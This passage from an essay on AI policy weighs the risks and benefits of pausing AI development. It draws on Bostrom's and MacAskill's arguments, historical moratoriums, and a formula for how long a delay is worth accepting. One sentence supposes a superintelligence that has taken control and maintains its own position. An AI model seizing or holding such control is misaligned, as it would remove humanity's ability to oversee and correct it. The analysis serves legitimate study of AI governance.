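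MacAskill sees similar dangers in the milder plan of relying on one leading project, because that project might become powerful enough to rule everyone else. He prefers a leading country in which several companies share power, a balanced coalition of democracies, or a fully global project. The first option brings back some of the competition that the lead was supposed to remove. The other two reduce the risk of dictatorship but need agreements that countries have not yet made.

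### How a pause could fail or never end

A pause that goes wrong can also leave the world with fewer options. Bostrom warns that if it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. AI development may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An agreement to pause may tempt some governments to cheat, or lead governments to accuse one another of cheating and start a conflict. The world would also still face the dangers of existing AI, such as its use in cyberattacks, without more advanced systems that might help.

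Progress might also be more abrupt when a pause ended. If companies stopped training larger models for five years while the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would resume with almost 100 times as much. They might then go through stages of development in months that would otherwise have taken years, and courts and legislatures would have no experience of the intermediate systems. Companies forbidden to train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, so the actual jump should be smaller. Countries could reduce it further by limiting chip production during the pause.

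Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could harden into a "de facto permaban". Governments could keep extending the pause, for a good reason each time, without ever deciding to make it permanent. Some past moratoriums have ended quickly, while others have lasted. Biologists who stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed them under safety rules within about two years. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling and promised to review it by 1990, but the halt is still in force. Ending it takes a three-quarters majority, so a minority can keep it in place. Whether a pause on AI lasts could similarly depend on whether it continues or lapses by default when countries disagree.

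A halt can also preserve the advantages of whoever was ahead when it began. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and the five still have their special status. Most people are probably safer as a result. But a similar treaty that let countries keep the AI they already had could give the countries that were ahead when it was signed a lasting military advantage.

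None of these arrangements is irreversible in the way a superintelligence might be. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A halt lasts only if governments keep enforcing it, whereas a superintelligence that had taken control could maintain its own position. This favours a pause when people are unsure, as long as enough countries can still leave it in practice, although being able to leave also makes the pause less reliable.

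Most of Bostrom's warnings concern pauses that are badly timed or badly enforced, and his own timing model supports a short pause once AGI exists. He also notes that campaigns for a pause might do some good even if they fail, for example by bringing more money to safety research. An adaptive speed limit of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo propose would avoid some of the problems he warns about, since the regulator could relax it as evidence came in.

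### The cost of delay over a billion years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked how much delay matters if every possible future life counts as much as the lives of people alive now. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars and that the resources around each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at once. If each lived for a century, a one-second delay in settling those stars would mean that about 30 trillion fewer people ever lived. With computer-simulated minds, the number would be vastly larger.

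Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, even though the argument above looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny share of the total. If the good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves the same amount on average. Anyone who simply adds up future lives should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years for that reduction.

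The same reasoning applies to a future that people survive but can't repair. Let *v* be the value of that future as a share of the good one. If a delay lowers the chance of the flawed future by Δ, and the good future would last *T* years, the longest delay worth accepting is

*d* = Δ × (1 − *v*) × *T*

For a reduction of one percentage point and a good future of a billion years, the formula gives these limits:

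| Outcome that becomes less likely | *v* | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny, as bad as the good future is good | −1 | 20 million years |
| Extinction | 0 | 10 million years |
| Lock-in of a society half as good as it could be | 0.5 | 5 million years |
| Lock-in of a society 99 per cent as good as it could be | 0.99 | 100,000 years |

On this view, even a small permanent flaw would justify a delay longer than recorded history. But the formula leaves out any other effects of the delay, and a pause might also cause lock-in. Suppose a ten-year pause makes the half-good society two percentage points less likely, a gain of 1 per cent of the good future's value. Suppose it also adds one percentage point to the chance of a permanent halt, after which people live decently on Earth but achieve only 1 per cent of what they could have. That is a loss of 0.99 per cent,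 so the two effects nearly cancel. The ten lost years hardly matter, since they are only a hundred-millionth of the total. For anyone who counts all future lives, the case for a pause depends almost entirely on whether it prevents more lock-in than it causes.

### How the answer depends on ethics

Someone who cares only about people alive today, and not about whether more people come to exist, would accept a delay of months rather than millions of years for the same reduction in risk. About 0.76 per cent of these people die each year. If superintelligence would save them, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of at most about 16 months. If the same reduction is in the risk of a flawed society, where their long lives would be half as good, the limit is eight months.

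The calculation also gives people in the distant future the same weight as people today. If each year counted 3 per cent less than the one before, a billion years would count for only as much as about 33 years at full weight, and the reduction in extinction risk would justify a delay of about four months. Many philosophers reject such discounting because they think a person's suffering matters equally whenever it happens.

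People will also disagree about *v*. Someone who thinks any peaceful and prosperous society is nearly as good as possible will put *v* close to 1 for most kinds of lock-in and worry mainly about extinction and tyranny. Others who think today's values contain serious errors, perhaps in how people treat animals or will treat AI systems, may put *v* far lower, even for a society that looks pleasant to live in.

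These disagreements matter less for a short pause. If a one-year pause reduced the risk of extinction by two percentage points and created no dangers of its own, it would be worthwhile whether one counts all future lives equally or only people alive today. On the second view, it would save about 2 per cent of the population and lose 0.76 per cent. A second year would be worthwhile on that view only if it reduced the risk by at least another 0.76 points, but someone who counts all future lives equally would accept it for almost any reduction.
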